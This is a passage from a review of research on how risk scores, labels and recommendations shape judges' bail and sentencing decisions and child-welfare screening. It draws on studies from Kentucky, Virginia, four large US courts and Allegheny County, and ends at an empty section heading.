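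Even some tools for general reoffending do not use the original ranges. For one such tool, Blais and colleagues centred the middle level on a two-year reoffending rate of 21.6%, because that was the rate among 16,782 men under supervision in Ontario. In the original system, 21.6% falls in level II.

The score of 1 that Varela and colleagues called "Low" is "Average" under the new system. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* describes a treatment programme where 45% of the people assessed moved from the lowest of five categories to level III, though their scores had not changed. Probation officers had referred many of them for help in deciding on mandatory treatment or closer supervision, so the new label could have affected those decisions.

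The same paper tested whether two tools put the same person at the same level. Among 1,404 men, the Static-99R and the part of another tool that measures treatable problems agreed in only 35% of cases. For about 18% of the men, the two ratings were two or more levels apart. The paper's counts imply that the tools would have agreed about 26% of the time by chance, because each puts so many men in the middle levels.

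The system only partly explains this poor result. The Static-99R mostly measures a man's past, while the other scale measures things that treatment might change, such as attitudes. A shared definition of "level III" doesn't ensure that different tools will place the same people in it. The system works better with similar tools. Blais and colleagues report that the Static-99R and a closely related tool agreed more often under the five levels than under their original categories.

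### Asking for a number

Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025) favour numbers over labels in their opinion piece *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the US Criminal Justice System*. They object that phrases like "high risk" leave room for preconceptions and stereotypes, and want tools to report "how much risk, and risk of what", with felonies separated from misdemeanours. They also want each tool to report how certain its prediction is. For example, a judge should learn that an estimate is less reliable if few people in the data had a record like the defendant's. They recommend regular audits of the tools in every jurisdiction.

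The case for stating "risk of what" is very strong. The juvenile court staff gave nearly identical estimates for a new crime and a probation violation, which they would have been very unlikely to do if the page had named one outcome and given its rate. Stating the outcome also takes little effort, because the developer already knows what the tool predicts.

Stating how much risk a person poses is harder. Many agencies have no reliable outcome rates, and nobody has published rates by risk level for the juvenile tools. Moore and colleagues cite the 2018 experiment with mock jurors as evidence that labels lead people to overestimate risk. But in that experiment, the jurors who received numbers did not commit more people as the risk rose. Printing a probability would give people more precise information, but they might not use it.

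### Putting the label and the rate together

A risk score can be presented as both a category and a number. Public Safety Canada's *Risk Communication for Offenders* reports that the most accurate messages expressed risk in several ways, for example by adding a probability and a graph to a category. Minnesota's corrections department already does something similar for its staff. In the State of Minnesota's *Supervision Standards Table*, level V is described as "virtually certain to reoffend", with an average rate of 90% and a range of 85% or higher.

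The experiment with former jurors supports combining labels with percentages. People who heard "medium" alone overestimated the risk, while people who heard it with a probability and a management plan did not. Adding the word to the number apparently did no harm. But the combined versions always included the label, the probability and the plan, and the risk was always medium, a word unlikely to clash with any moderate percentage.

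When a label sounds very different from its rate, a judge could be left wondering which to believe. An example is "high risk" beside 14.7%, the routine figure for a Static-99R score of 6. The officials in the 2013 Pennsylvania survey faced a similar conflict between the printed information and their own impressions. For one drug offender with a low-risk score, their estimates fell but stayed far above the printed outcome rate.

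Nobody in these studies gave judges a label alone, a rate alone and both together, at several levels of risk, and then compared their decisions. Such an experiment would need cases where the label and the rate seem to conflict, and some where the label conflicts with the file. (Records from Kentucky and Virginia show how judges responded to labels in real cases.)

Until someone runs it, the most defensible format is probably a relative label with a local rate beside it, because each corrects a likely misreading of the other. For a score of 6, a report could read, "Well above average for men convicted of sexual offences. About 15% of men with this score had a new sexual offence within five years." The first sentence keeps a reader from treating a 6 like a 1, and the second shows that most men who are well above average do not reoffend in this way.

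## Kentucky and Virginia: what risk labels did to real decisions

Unlike the experiments with invented cases, court records from Kentucky and Virginia show how judges responded to risk labels when people could go to jail as a result. The Kentucky records also make it possible to separate the label, such as "moderate", from the recommended action, such as release without bail money. Officials usually receive the two together.

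### How a cut-off can serve as an experiment

To see what a risk label does, researchers can compare defendants just below and just above the cut-off. Comparing everyone labelled "moderate" with everyone labelled "high" cannot show this, because the "high" group also has longer criminal records. In Kentucky in 2011, a defendant with 13 points was "moderate" and one with 14 was "high", and judges heard only the label. If judges treated two such similar people very differently, the label is the likely reason.

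The person with 14 points is still slightly riskier than the person with 13, so judges might be a little stricter with that person even without a label. Researchers therefore fit a line through the decisions on each side of the cut-off and measure the gap between the two lines there, a method economists call regression discontinuity. In an invented example, the share of defendants released without paying is 30% at a score of 13 and falls by one percentage point for each extra point of score, so the trend predicts 29% at 14. If the actual share at 14 is 21%, the estimated effect of the label is a drop of 8 percentage points.

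The estimate is right only if nothing else that matters to the judge changes abruptly at the same score. Researchers can check this for recorded facts, such as age and charge, but not for unrecorded ones. The result also applies only near the cut-off, so it cannot show how the label "high" affects decisions about someone with 22 points.

### Kentucky's labels and the 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. The tool it used from March 2011 to mid-2013 gave points for facts such as a pending case or an earlier missed court date. Totals of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 to 24 high. Within 24 hours of booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge set bail in a few minutes, without the defendant on the call.

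Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect in June 2011, after the state's incarcerated population had grown sharply. The law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the score.

Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk". That judgment can rest on very little evidence. Demontez Campbell was arrested at his home in Hardin County in about 2018, after Kentucky had changed tools. The Intercept (2020) reported that the authorities considered him a flight risk because he came from Louisville, about an hour's drive away.

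For almost three months in 2011, Kentucky's judges could hear the label "moderate" without a recommendation, and for the next two years they heard it with one. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) used this change to separate the label's effect from the recommendation's in about 131,000 initial bail decisions. The table shows how much more often defendants on the lower-risk side of each cut-off avoided money bail.

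| Cut-off | Before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 6.7 points | 8.3 points |
| Moderate to high | 6.1 points | 13.7 points |

At the cut-off between low and moderate, only the label changes, because both groups had no recommendation before the law and the same one after it. The 8.3-point jump is therefore evidence that the label alone affected real decisions.

The result at the cut-off between moderate and high is harder to interpret, because the method assumes that defendants just below and just above the cut-off are similar, and here they are not. About 40% of those just below it have a prior felony conviction, compared with about 60% of those just above it. A judge who hears about a prior felony may be stricter whatever the label is, so the 6.1 points can't be attributed to the label alone.

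The felony rate jumped by nearly the same amount before and after the law. Subtracting the earlier jump from the later one therefore removes both the felony effect and the label effect, leaving 13.7 − 6.1 = 7.6 percentage points as the effect of the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 avoided money bail, so this is a relative increase of almost half. The subtraction assumes that any other changes at the cut-off are equal in both periods, which is a weaker assumption than the previous one.

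The 7.6 is approximate for two reasons. The data from before the law cover less than three months, so the 6.1 is imprecise. The law also required judges to consider the label, which had been optional. If some judges had ignored labels before June 2011, part of the 7.6 comes from those judges hearing the label for the first time.

Albright uses the other cut-off to estimate how often judges already used the labels before the law. The jump there was 6.7 points before the law and 8.3 after, a ratio which suggests that judges already used the labels in about 81% of cases. Correcting for this lowers the effect of the recommendation to 6.2 points. The correction is probably slightly too large, because it also scales up the felony effect, and judges could hear about felonies whether or not they heard the label. On these assumptions, the effect of the recommendation is between 6.2 and 7.6 points.

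The revised version of the paper, Albright (2025), leaves out offences for which the same law directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests. It estimates the relative increase at 30 to 40% for cases near the cut-off.

So the label and the recommendation each seem to have moved decisions by about 6 to 8 points. Putting "high, moderate, or low" on the form would probably change some decisions by the judges who want it there, even if nobody tells them how to use it.

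A 2018 study by the economist Bo Cowgill supports this. It looked at the cut-offs between COMPAS labels and, according to Albright, also found that abrupt changes in risk labels affected criminal proceedings. But a jump at a cut-off cannot by itself separate the effect of a label from the effect of any advice that comes with it. Separating the two required Kentucky's change of law.

### Why a recommendation adds to a label

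A judge who already knows that a defendant is rated "moderate" risk learns nothing more about the defendant from a recommendation that applies to everyone with that rating. If judges cared only about predicting risk, House Bill 463 should not have changed the decisions of those who already knew the ratings.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes what a mistake costs the judge. Voters and newspapers may blame a judge who releases someone without bail if that person then commits a crime. If the legislature recommended the release, it takes some of the blame. In Albright's model, a judge sets money bail when

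d × J < p × R,

where d is the chance that money bail keeps the defendant in jail, J is the cost to the judge of jailing someone, p is the chance that the defendant would miss court or be rearrested if released without money bail, and R is the cost to the judge when that happens.

Suppose half of those who get money bail stay in jail, J is 1 and R is 4. The judge then sets money bail when p is above 12.5%. If the recommendation halves R to 2, the threshold rises to 25%. A defendant with a 20% risk now avoids money bail, although nobody has learned anything new about that defendant. (The numbers are invented.)

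To test this, Albright looked at people charged with misdemeanours who scored 0, about 7% of all cases. They had no missed court dates, pending cases or convictions, so a judge could easily see without a label that they were low risk. Their chance of avoiding money bail still rose by 14 to 15 percentage points after the law, from 66%, and new information about risk is unlikely to explain that increase.

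The result fits the theory about blame but does not prove it. Judges may have thought they should respect the legislature's wishes, or the recommendation may have become the easy default on a hurried phone call. The reason matters because if judges want protection from blame, a recommendation from a vendor or a probation department would presumably influence them less than one written into law.

The recommendation was also much more lenient than existing practice. It covered the 90% of cases that were low or moderate risk, but before the law only 32% of defendants had avoided money bail. A legislature that wanted to keep bail decisions as they were would have recommended lenient bail only for scores below 4, not below 14. The same scores could have supported either policy, so choosing the cut-off was again a value judgment. Judges did not hear that number on the phone.

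### From bail decisions to releases

Across all low-risk and moderate-risk cases, the share of defendants who avoided money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%. Decisions about high-risk defendants hardly changed. The relative increase was largest near the cut-off. At a score of 13, the increase was 10 percentage points on a base of 18%, while at a score of 0 it was 15 percentage points on a base of 60%.

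The law did much less to get people out of jail. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by only 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. If judges had always followed the recommendation, it would have risen by 37 points, to 100%.

These two results are compatible, because many people who get money bail pay it. If about 31% of defendants avoided money bail at the first decision but 63% were eventually released, then roughly half of those released must have paid or had their bail changed later. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different studies. Dropping the requirement spared such people the expense without changing whether they were released. Judges may also have followed the recommendation mostly for people who would have been released anyway.

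Megan Stevenson, who published an early study of the law in 2018, found that the changes also eroded as judges returned to their old habits. Albright's data stop two years after the law took effect, so the 15 points may overstate the recommendation's long-term effect.

### The same label for Black and white defendants

An early version of Albright's study found in 2019 that judges overrode the recommendation for "moderate" defendants more often when the defendant was Black, as The Intercept reported. The 2024 version found that, among low-risk and moderate-risk defendants combined, the law raised the share who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. White and Black defendants had avoided money bail at similar rates before the law, but afterwards a gap of about 10 points opened between those whose labels carried the same recommendation.

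Most of the gap between Black and white defendants arose because judges who saw more Black defendants followed the recommendation less often for everyone. A judge whose caseload had 10 percentage points more Black defendants responded about 4 points less. Little of the gap came from a typical judge taking "moderate" more seriously when the defendant was white. When Albright allowed each judge to have their own response to the law, the gap shrank by three quarters, and what remained could easily be chance.

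In an invented example, one county has 90 white defendants and 10 Black defendants, and the judge becomes 20 points more lenient towards all of them. Another county has 50 of each, and the judge becomes 6 points more lenient towards all of them. Neither judge treats the races differently. But across both counties, leniency rises by 15 points for white defendants and by about 8 for Black defendants, because most of the Black defendants are in the second county.

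Kentucky's population is distributed in much this way. In over half of its counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, but in a handful of counties more than 30% are. Stevenson had also found that differences between local courts accounted for the law's effect on racial disparities.

It is unclear why the judges in those counties responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover where the population is more racially mixed, but lists other possible reasons, including the judges' experience and how often people they had released got into trouble.

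If each judge already interprets "moderate" the same way for every defendant, training judges to do so would do little to close the racial gap, but getting the more reluctant judges to follow the recommendation would help. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, because more of them had scores in the high range. The actual difference was 9.3 points, and judges' discretion accounted for the additional 6. A critic could still object to the tool over the 3.3 points.

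### Virginia's tool for alternatives to prison

Virginia was the first state to build risk assessment into its sentencing guidelines in order to divert people from prison. Its Nonviolent Risk Assessment scores people convicted of certain drug and property offences. Those who score as low risk become eligible for an alternative sentence, though the judge can refuse one. Crossing the cut-off changes both the label and the recommendation, so a jump in sentences there would measure their combined effect. The same was true of Kentucky's moderate-to-high cut-off after the law.

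In 2016, 46% of the people who qualified for the assessment scored as low risk, and 42% of those received an alternative sentence. The 42% does not measure the tool's effect, since some of these people would have received an alternative anyway. The rate of alternative sentences for low-risk defendants also varied very widely between judges and between judicial circuits.

In a 2024 study summarized by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac examined how Virginia's judges departed from the recommendations. Age, marital status and employment each predicted departures towards a more lenient sentence, while race predicted departures towards longer sentences for Black defendants.

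A judge could defend some of these departures. Risk tools usually count youth against a person, while many judges see it as a reason for mercy because young people are less to blame. A judge could also be more lenient with someone who has a job and may lose it by going to prison. The racial difference is much harder to defend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think it suggests bias, though court records leave out much of what a judge sees and hears, and some of that could differ by race.

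Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. Sentences would have been shorter and fewer people would have gone to prison or jail, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The legislature had wanted roughly this tradeoff. But the simulation assumes that people whom judges locked up would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges had good reasons, not recorded by the tool, to think the people they locked up were more likely to reoffend, the increase in reoffending would be larger than the simulation suggests.

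The recommendations lost influence over time, as they had in Kentucky. This goes against a common fear that officials will rely on a tool more and more until they stop thinking for themselves.

### What Virginia's judges thought of it

A survey of Virginia judges helps explain why so many low-risk people did not receive an alternative sentence. A strong majority of the judges agreed that sentences for eligible people should take the risk of reoffending into account, but a strong majority also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment. Judges used alternative sentences more where more mental health and addiction services were available. This is only a correlation, but a simple explanation is that judges cannot send people to treatment programmes that don't exist.

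Judges had also received almost no training on risk assessment, and some were not fully aware that the tool was available to them. Pruss found similar confusion among judges in Pennsylvania, where the form showed no label. Virginia's experience suggests that a label does not prevent this confusion.

A sizeable minority of the judges were very uncomfortable with using risk assessment at sentencing. One paid little attention to the worksheets and added, "I also don't go to psychics." Others were content to treat the tool as an aid to their own judgment. (Interviews in four large courts explored such reasons in more depth.)

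The researchers who ran the survey recommended explaining risk information better, both in training and on the page, so that judges can understand it in the setting where they use it. They also wanted clearer rules on how judges should use the information in a decision. They thought states should regularly check what judges do with a tool, as well as whether it predicts accurately.

The last suggestion is the easiest to support. A validation study of Virginia's tool could have shown that it ranked people well without showing that most of the low-risk group received no alternative sentence. The case for better explanations is less certain, because the survey did not test whether they would change sentencing decisions. They might help a judge who distrusts the score or doesn't know about it, but not one who already understands it and has no programme to offer.

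### How well judges do when they override

Judges often override these tools. A federal judge found that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from recommendations to release people as much as 66% of the time. Whether such departures are mistakes depends on what the judge disagrees with. A Kentucky judge could accept that a defendant was "moderate" and still want money bail, because the judge tolerated less risk than the legislature did. Rearrest counts can't settle that policy disagreement. Other judges override a tool because they think its estimate is wrong for a particular defendant, a belief that can be tested.

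*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) uses bail decisions from a large mid-Atlantic city to compare each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, the comparison is with releasing the 70 who have the lowest scores. By this measure, a judge does worse than the tool only by choosing the wrong people to release, not by being stricter or more lenient than the tool recommends.

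Nobody knows what detained people would have done if released. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this by relying on the court's practice of assigning cases to judges almost at random, so that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The more lenient the judge, the more complete the record of what defendants do after release. By following the trend from strict judges to lenient ones, the researchers estimated what would happen if everyone below a given score were released. The method depends on that trend continuing to the point where no one is detained, but other ways of making the estimate gave similar results.

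On average, judges' overrides made decisions worse, raising the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose whom to override no better than chance.

The more accurate and less accurate judges overrode the tool about equally often, and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used facts that the tool did not have. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors, which predict more. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after another defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the more accurate judges said they attached more importance to mental health, substance abuse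 and financial resources.

This helps explain why judges can value their discretion highly and still use it badly on average. Facts outside the score can improve a decision, and a few judges evidently know which ones, but judges get too little feedback to tell easily whether they are among those few. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges to concentrate on the most relevant facts that the tool leaves out. Showing judges the method might help with this, because they need to know what the score includes to know what it leaves out. The study did not test either the teaching or the disclosure.

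The results may also not carry over to other tools, since judges in Dane County did better than the PSA alone. Advising judges to override a tool less often makes sense only where someone has shown that the local tool does better than they do.

### How much is known about judges' responses

In their March 2026 review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial release and sentencing decisions. They give most weight to the Dane County trial, where judges followed the PSA's recommendations 70% of the time without becoming more accurate. They also find no sign that judges rely on the tools too much.

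Some of the other evidence they cite could support a larger effect. An earlier pooled analysis of 22 studies found that the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a risk tool. If half of defendants would otherwise have been incarcerated, that would reduce the share to about 39%. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, so the true effect could be much smaller.

The review does not cite Albright's study, which found a large effect on one kind of decision. Even so, the 4-point rise in Kentucky's release rate fits the review's conclusion well.

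Dyevre and Shahvaroughi see large gaps in what is known about how judges respond to advice and why some respond more than others. Most studies also cannot show which part of the advice mattered, because courts tend to introduce a score, a label and a recommendation together. If a court does this and sees little change, it learns almost nothing about whether its judges ignored the label, misread it, or understood it and disagreed with the recommendation. A court could find out by introducing the parts at different times, as Kentucky did by accident.

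## Four large criminal courts: when judges cite a score and when they leave it out

In *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2024) asked 27 judges in four large American cities how they used risk scores to defend their decisions, which court records don't show. The judges cited a score when it helped them justify a decision, and dismissed it or left it out when it didn't.

The 27 judges were 44% of those who heard pretrial cases in the four courts, which Esthappan identifies only by region (Northwest, Midwest, South and West). Esthappan interviewed them by video between July 2022 and July 2023, for 52 minutes on average, and also spent 50 hours watching hearings in the Midwest court. Interviews with 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders provided background. Court administrators referred some of the participants, so judges who view the tools favourably may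 be overrepresented.

In the transcripts, the same judge often both welcomed and rejected the scores, although Esthappan had expected each judge to do one or the other. Esthappan therefore sorted the passages by whether the judge was describing pressure from the caseload, the law or the public.

Each court used a different tool. All four counted age, current and pending charges, and past arrests, convictions and missed court dates. Three added drug or alcohol use and education or work, two added home and family life, and one added attitudes. Before a hearing, judges had only the police's account of the arrest. At the hearing, a pretrial officer presented the score, and the prosecutor and defence lawyer argued for an outcome. Hearings most often took about five minutes.

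### Three situations

A judge Esthappan calls Judge Brown described two ways of reading a high score. When he had time, he looked for the facts that had produced it and decided whether he agreed. When he had rushed into court unprepared, he turned first to the score, thinking, "I don't have time to go through all the file." An explanation of the method would help him when he has time to read the file, but he would probably skip it when he doesn't.

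Judge Garcia's examples involve the law, which required judges both to impose the least restrictive conditions and to protect the public. In one case, a 62-year-old with a high score had a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, and the pretrial staff recommended maximum conditions or electronic monitoring. Garcia refused because the score came from a long criminal record. Months later, Esthappan watched her handle six cases in half an hour using a standard script. In the seventh, the defendant had a low score but faced a battery charge involving an extended magazine, which lets a gun hold more ammunition than normal. Garcia interrupted the defence lawyer to order detention and said the nature of the charge outweighed the score.

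Judge Hall spoke most openly about public pressure. When a victim wanted someone locked up and Hall disagreed, he would tell the court that a risk assessment guided the decision. "Sometimes we'll use it as a justification," he said, for a decision the victim doesn't want.

Judges also routinely cited the tools. Most hearings that Esthappan watched began with a statement such as "The decisions I make today are guided by a statistically validated risk assessment." When a score was inconvenient, judges said they were ruling "despite" it and added a brief moral assessment of the case.

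### Whether citing scores favours punishment

Esthappan concludes that judges used scores mainly to justify punitive decisions, and argues that they did so because they face more blame for releasing people than for detaining them. If a judge releases someone with a high score who then commits a crime, the score becomes evidence against the judge, whereas nobody learns whether a detained person with a low score would have stayed out of trouble. Judges in the South court called this fear the "local newspaper rule," meaning that they didn't want to read about today's decision in tomorrow's paper.

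The imbalance is real, but the interviews are better evidence that judges use scores selectively than that this selective use favors harsher decisions. Judge Hall cited the score to resist a demand for detention. Judge Garcia ordered detention against the score, so the score could not justify the order. Judge Miller advised following the tool for anyone the judge already meant to release without payment, because it was "more accurate than your gut".

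Evidence from elsewhere also suggests that scores can shield judges from blame for either lenient or harsh decisions. Albright found that Kentucky's lenient recommendations made judges more lenient. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, 54% of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining went free before trial, while 12% of those it recommended releasing stayed in jail. Because the tool recommended detention for only 16% of defendants, there were about nine lenient departures from its recommendations and ten harsh ones per 100 cases.

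### A public reason that needs no understanding

A judge can cite a score knowing only the number and that someone validated the tool, without knowing what went into the score or what outcome rate it corresponds to. Frequent citation is therefore poor evidence that judges understand a tool, trust it or let it affect their decisions.

Suppose a tool recommends release for 80 of every 100 defendants, and a judge who decides before seeing the recommendation also releases 80. If the recommendations and the decisions are unrelated, they will agree on 64 releases and 4 detentions. A judge who cites the tool whenever it agrees will then cite it to support 68 of the 100 decisions, though it changed none of them. In practice the agreement would be higher, because judges and tools both consider criminal records.

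Judges' reports fit this account. In a 2019 national survey by Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, which Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said they always or often decided in line with the tool's recommendation, but only 63% said they always or often agreed with the score. If the same judges answered both questions, at least 16% usually decided in line with the tool's recommendation without usually agreeing with its score.

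A better explanation may only give such judges a better justification for the same decisions. If Judge Hall's report had included a local outcome rate, he could have told the victim that, say, 88 of every 100 people with this score came to court and were not rearrested. The victim could understand that reason, and it is more honest than a general appeal to validated science, but the defendant would get the same bond. If a court asked Judge Hall whether the new page was useful, he would say yes, even though a study of his decisions would find no effect.

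Better justifications are still useful, because a defence lawyer can challenge listed facts and points more easily than a bare label. But explaining the formula would not remove every doubt, because a table of weights does not show how an officer filled in the form. Judges in the South court were more sceptical of the scores than judges elsewhere, and they also hardly knew the pretrial officers who prepared them.

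### What pretrial officers change first

*Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) examines the people who fill in the risk assessment form. Riley interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work, 48 of them in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions to observe officers, bail hearings and jails. Virginia's pretrial tool, which is separate from its sentencing tool, relies partly on an interview in jail. A decision matrix combines the risk level with the type of charge to recommend release or detention.

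Riley uses "override" broadly, to mean anything officers do that they expect to change the tool's inputs or output. Riley compares overrides on four dimensions: whether rules govern them, whether they leave a record that points to a particular officer, who can see them, and whether they break an explicit rule. The table compares the practices Riley describes on these dimensions and adds a common reason for a missing score.

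| What happens | What reaches the judge | What the judge may not learn |
|---|---|---|
| The officer formally overrides the recommendation | The officer's recommendation and a written reason | Whether fear of blame lay behind the reason |
| The officer leaves the recommendation alone but adds a note on aggravating or mitigating facts | The recommendation and the note | That the note can be a way around the limit on formal overrides |
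| The officer interprets an ambiguous question | One answer and the score it produces | That a colleague would have answered differently |
| The officer tries several answers before choosing one | One answer and the score it produces | That the officer knew how each answer would change the recommendation |
| Nobody interviews the defendant | No score, and perhaps a note that the defendant did not cooperate | Whether jail staff ever properly offered the interview |

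Under state guidelines, officers should not formally override more than 15% of recommendations. The limit helps keep recorded recommendations consistent, but it also gives officers a reason to use less visible methods. An agency that counted only formal overrides could report high compliance while its staff were using notes to influence judges.

Ambiguous questions can change a score without anyone breaking a rule. One officer counted a person as employed at 20 hours of work a week, whether or not the job was on the books. A colleague in the same agency required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs. Someone who did odd jobs for 25 hours a week would be employed on the first officer's form and unemployed on the second's. The judge would see the answer and could know its exact weight, but still not know that the officers defined employment differently.

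Another officer admitted to trying different answers to the employment and drug questions when a defendant was close to the cut-off for a release recommendation. The officer would "go back and play with it" to see whether the change mattered, which it usually didn't. When it did, the officer sometimes gave the defendant the favourable answer. This is a misuse of counterfactual explanation, because the officer finds out which answer would change the outcome and then chooses which answer to record.

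Officers gave several reasons for overriding. One recommended jail for homeless people who used heroin daily, fearing they would die if released, which the tool does not predict. Another never recommended bond for people charged with child sex offences, "based just on the optics of the charge". A third opposed release in rape cases so that someone else would take any blame: "I am overriding a computer, let the judge override me." One agency printed a disclaimer on its reports that the computer had generated the recommendation, which did not reflect the staff's opinions.

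Together with the interviews in the four courts, this suggests how a decision can be made without anyone taking responsibility for it. The officer attributes the recommendation to the computer or leaves a risky release to the judge, and the judge then tells the public that a validated tool guided the decision.

Officers' interventions can also give judges useful information. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, officers recommended an override in about 8% of cases, nearly always towards detention, and needed a supervisor's approval to do so. Fear of blame would produce this pattern, but the aggravating factors that officers noted, such as a threat to a victim, did help predict missed court dates and new arrests. A judge can weigh such a reason when it is written on the report, but can't weigh an officer's concern when the officer just changes an answer about employment without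 saying so.

### Whether judges know something the tool does not

A more flattering explanation for selective use is that judges set scores aside when they know relevant facts that the tool lacks. In Judge Garcia's cases, the extended magazine was new information because her tool did not count weapons. But the tool had already counted the 62-year-old's long record. She thought the record deserved less weight, and she may have been right, but that judgment does not require special knowledge of the case.

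*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the flattering explanation. The researchers analysed 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. For each magistrate, they looked for simple rules that would reproduce the decisions, each rule being a short chain of yes-or-no questions about recorded facts such as age and earlier warrants. About 18% of the decisions fitted none of the good rules for that magistrate. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these and traced every one to a mistake on a form, a record from outside the county, or a detail missing from the data. One defendant had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere.

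This shows that judges often have relevant facts that a database lacks, but it is weaker evidence that those facts determined the decisions. The researchers relied on the magistrates' own written reasons, and a judge can write down a good reason after deciding on other grounds. They also do not report reading the reasons for decisions that the rules did predict, where details missing from the database might have been just as common. The researchers did not examine how the magistrates used risk scores.

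Its comparison of magistrates suggests that they were not relying on special knowledge. In pairs of similar cases, the same magistrate made the same decision 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Unrecorded facts should reduce both figures about equally, so they cannot easily explain the gap. Part of the gap may come from differences in caseloads, and part from the researchers' choice to first drop the decisions that did not fit each magistrate's own rules. The rest presumably comes from differences between the magistrates themselves.

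Angelova and colleagues tested more directly whether extra facts helped judges, by predicting judges' decisions from only the facts the tool used. The minority of judges who seemed likely to beat the tool made better decisions than these predictions, so their additional information helped. The other judges did worse than the predictions, so they would have made fewer mistakes by applying their usual habits to the facts the tool used and ignoring everything else.

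After another defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime, the same judges' release rates fell by an average of 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth. Rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones. Facts about the later defendants could not explain the drop. Angelova and colleagues favour the explanation that the arrest was vivid in the judges' memories, but fear of a bad headline could also explain it.

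Judges may also set scores aside because they are considering something other than risk. For *The Intuitive-Override Model*, DeMichele, Comfort and colleagues interviewed judges who used the Public Safety Assessment in three jurisdictions. The judges described a tension between the statistics and their efforts to learn about a defendant's life, and they used criminal history partly to judge how blameworthy someone was. A risk score does not measure blame, so no explanation of the score would remove this reason for setting it aside.

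A court could separate these motives by asking any judge who departs from a recommendation to name a fact that the score leaves out. The judge would need a list of what the score includes. The extended magazine would qualify because it isn't on that list. A judge could still depart because of the long record, which the score already counts, but would have to defend that as a disagreement about how much weight the record should get.

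The reason a judge states may not be the real one. Esthappan suggests studying courtroom transcripts to measure how scores affect decisions. The best setting would be a randomized trial like the one in Utah that Imai and colleagues analysed, where the researchers had all the information the judges had. If judges cited the tool constantly but decided cases the same way with and without it, they would mostly be citing it to justify decisions they would have made anyway.

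## Child protection in Allegheny County: a score for call screeners

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare hotline staff use a risk score to help decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has scored reports of possible neglect from 1 to 20. Some of its early scores were wrong, which gave researchers a rare chance to see whether officials follow a faulty score when they haven't been told it is wrong.

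State law requires an investigation when a report alleges abuse, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse. The county decides whether to investigate the rest, about four in five reports, which mostly concern neglect, truancy or parents' drug use. A call screener questions the caller, searches county records, runs the tool and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision.

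The score estimates the chance that a judge will order a child's removal from home within two years of the report, according to the county's Department of Human Services (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county dropped that outcome because it meant a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

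Like a COMPAS score, the number is relative, so a 20 marks the riskiest twentieth. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, so if three siblings score 6, 9 and 17, the screen shows 17.

### The display and its defaults

At the ends of the scale, the screen shows a label instead of a number, and the software preselects a decision. The table applies the county's 2024 rules to four invented households.

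| Highest score | Children's ages | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 4 and 9 | "High-risk protocol" | Investigate |
| 19 | 17 | 19 | None |
| 12 | 8 and 11 | "Low-risk protocol" | Do not investigate |
| 12 | 5 and 11 | 12 | None |

Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. A supervisor must explicitly approve closing a high-risk report, but not investigating a low-risk one, according to Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*. They also describe an earlier low-risk rule that covered only scores below 11 in households with no child under 12. The 2024 rule is much wider, so it steers more families away from investigation at the same level of predicted risk.

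The score can affect which families investigators visit, but the investigators never see it, so it cannot directly influence their conclusions.

### Public documents and untrained users

The county has published an unusual amount about the tool. Allegheny County DHS's *Developing Predictive Risk Models* (2019) collects the methodology, an ethical analysis, the county's response to it, and outside evaluations. But a screener could not add up this score by hand, the way a lawyer can add up a Public Safety Assessment score. The developers started from about 800 items of data on each report.

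Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, report that the tool's designers and administrators deliberately told screeners little about the model because they feared that staff who understood it would adjust the inputs to get the score they wanted. The fear was reasonable, since some of Virginia's pretrial officers did exactly that. The odd result was that the county's own training left out a method that anyone could read about online.

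### When the scores were wrong

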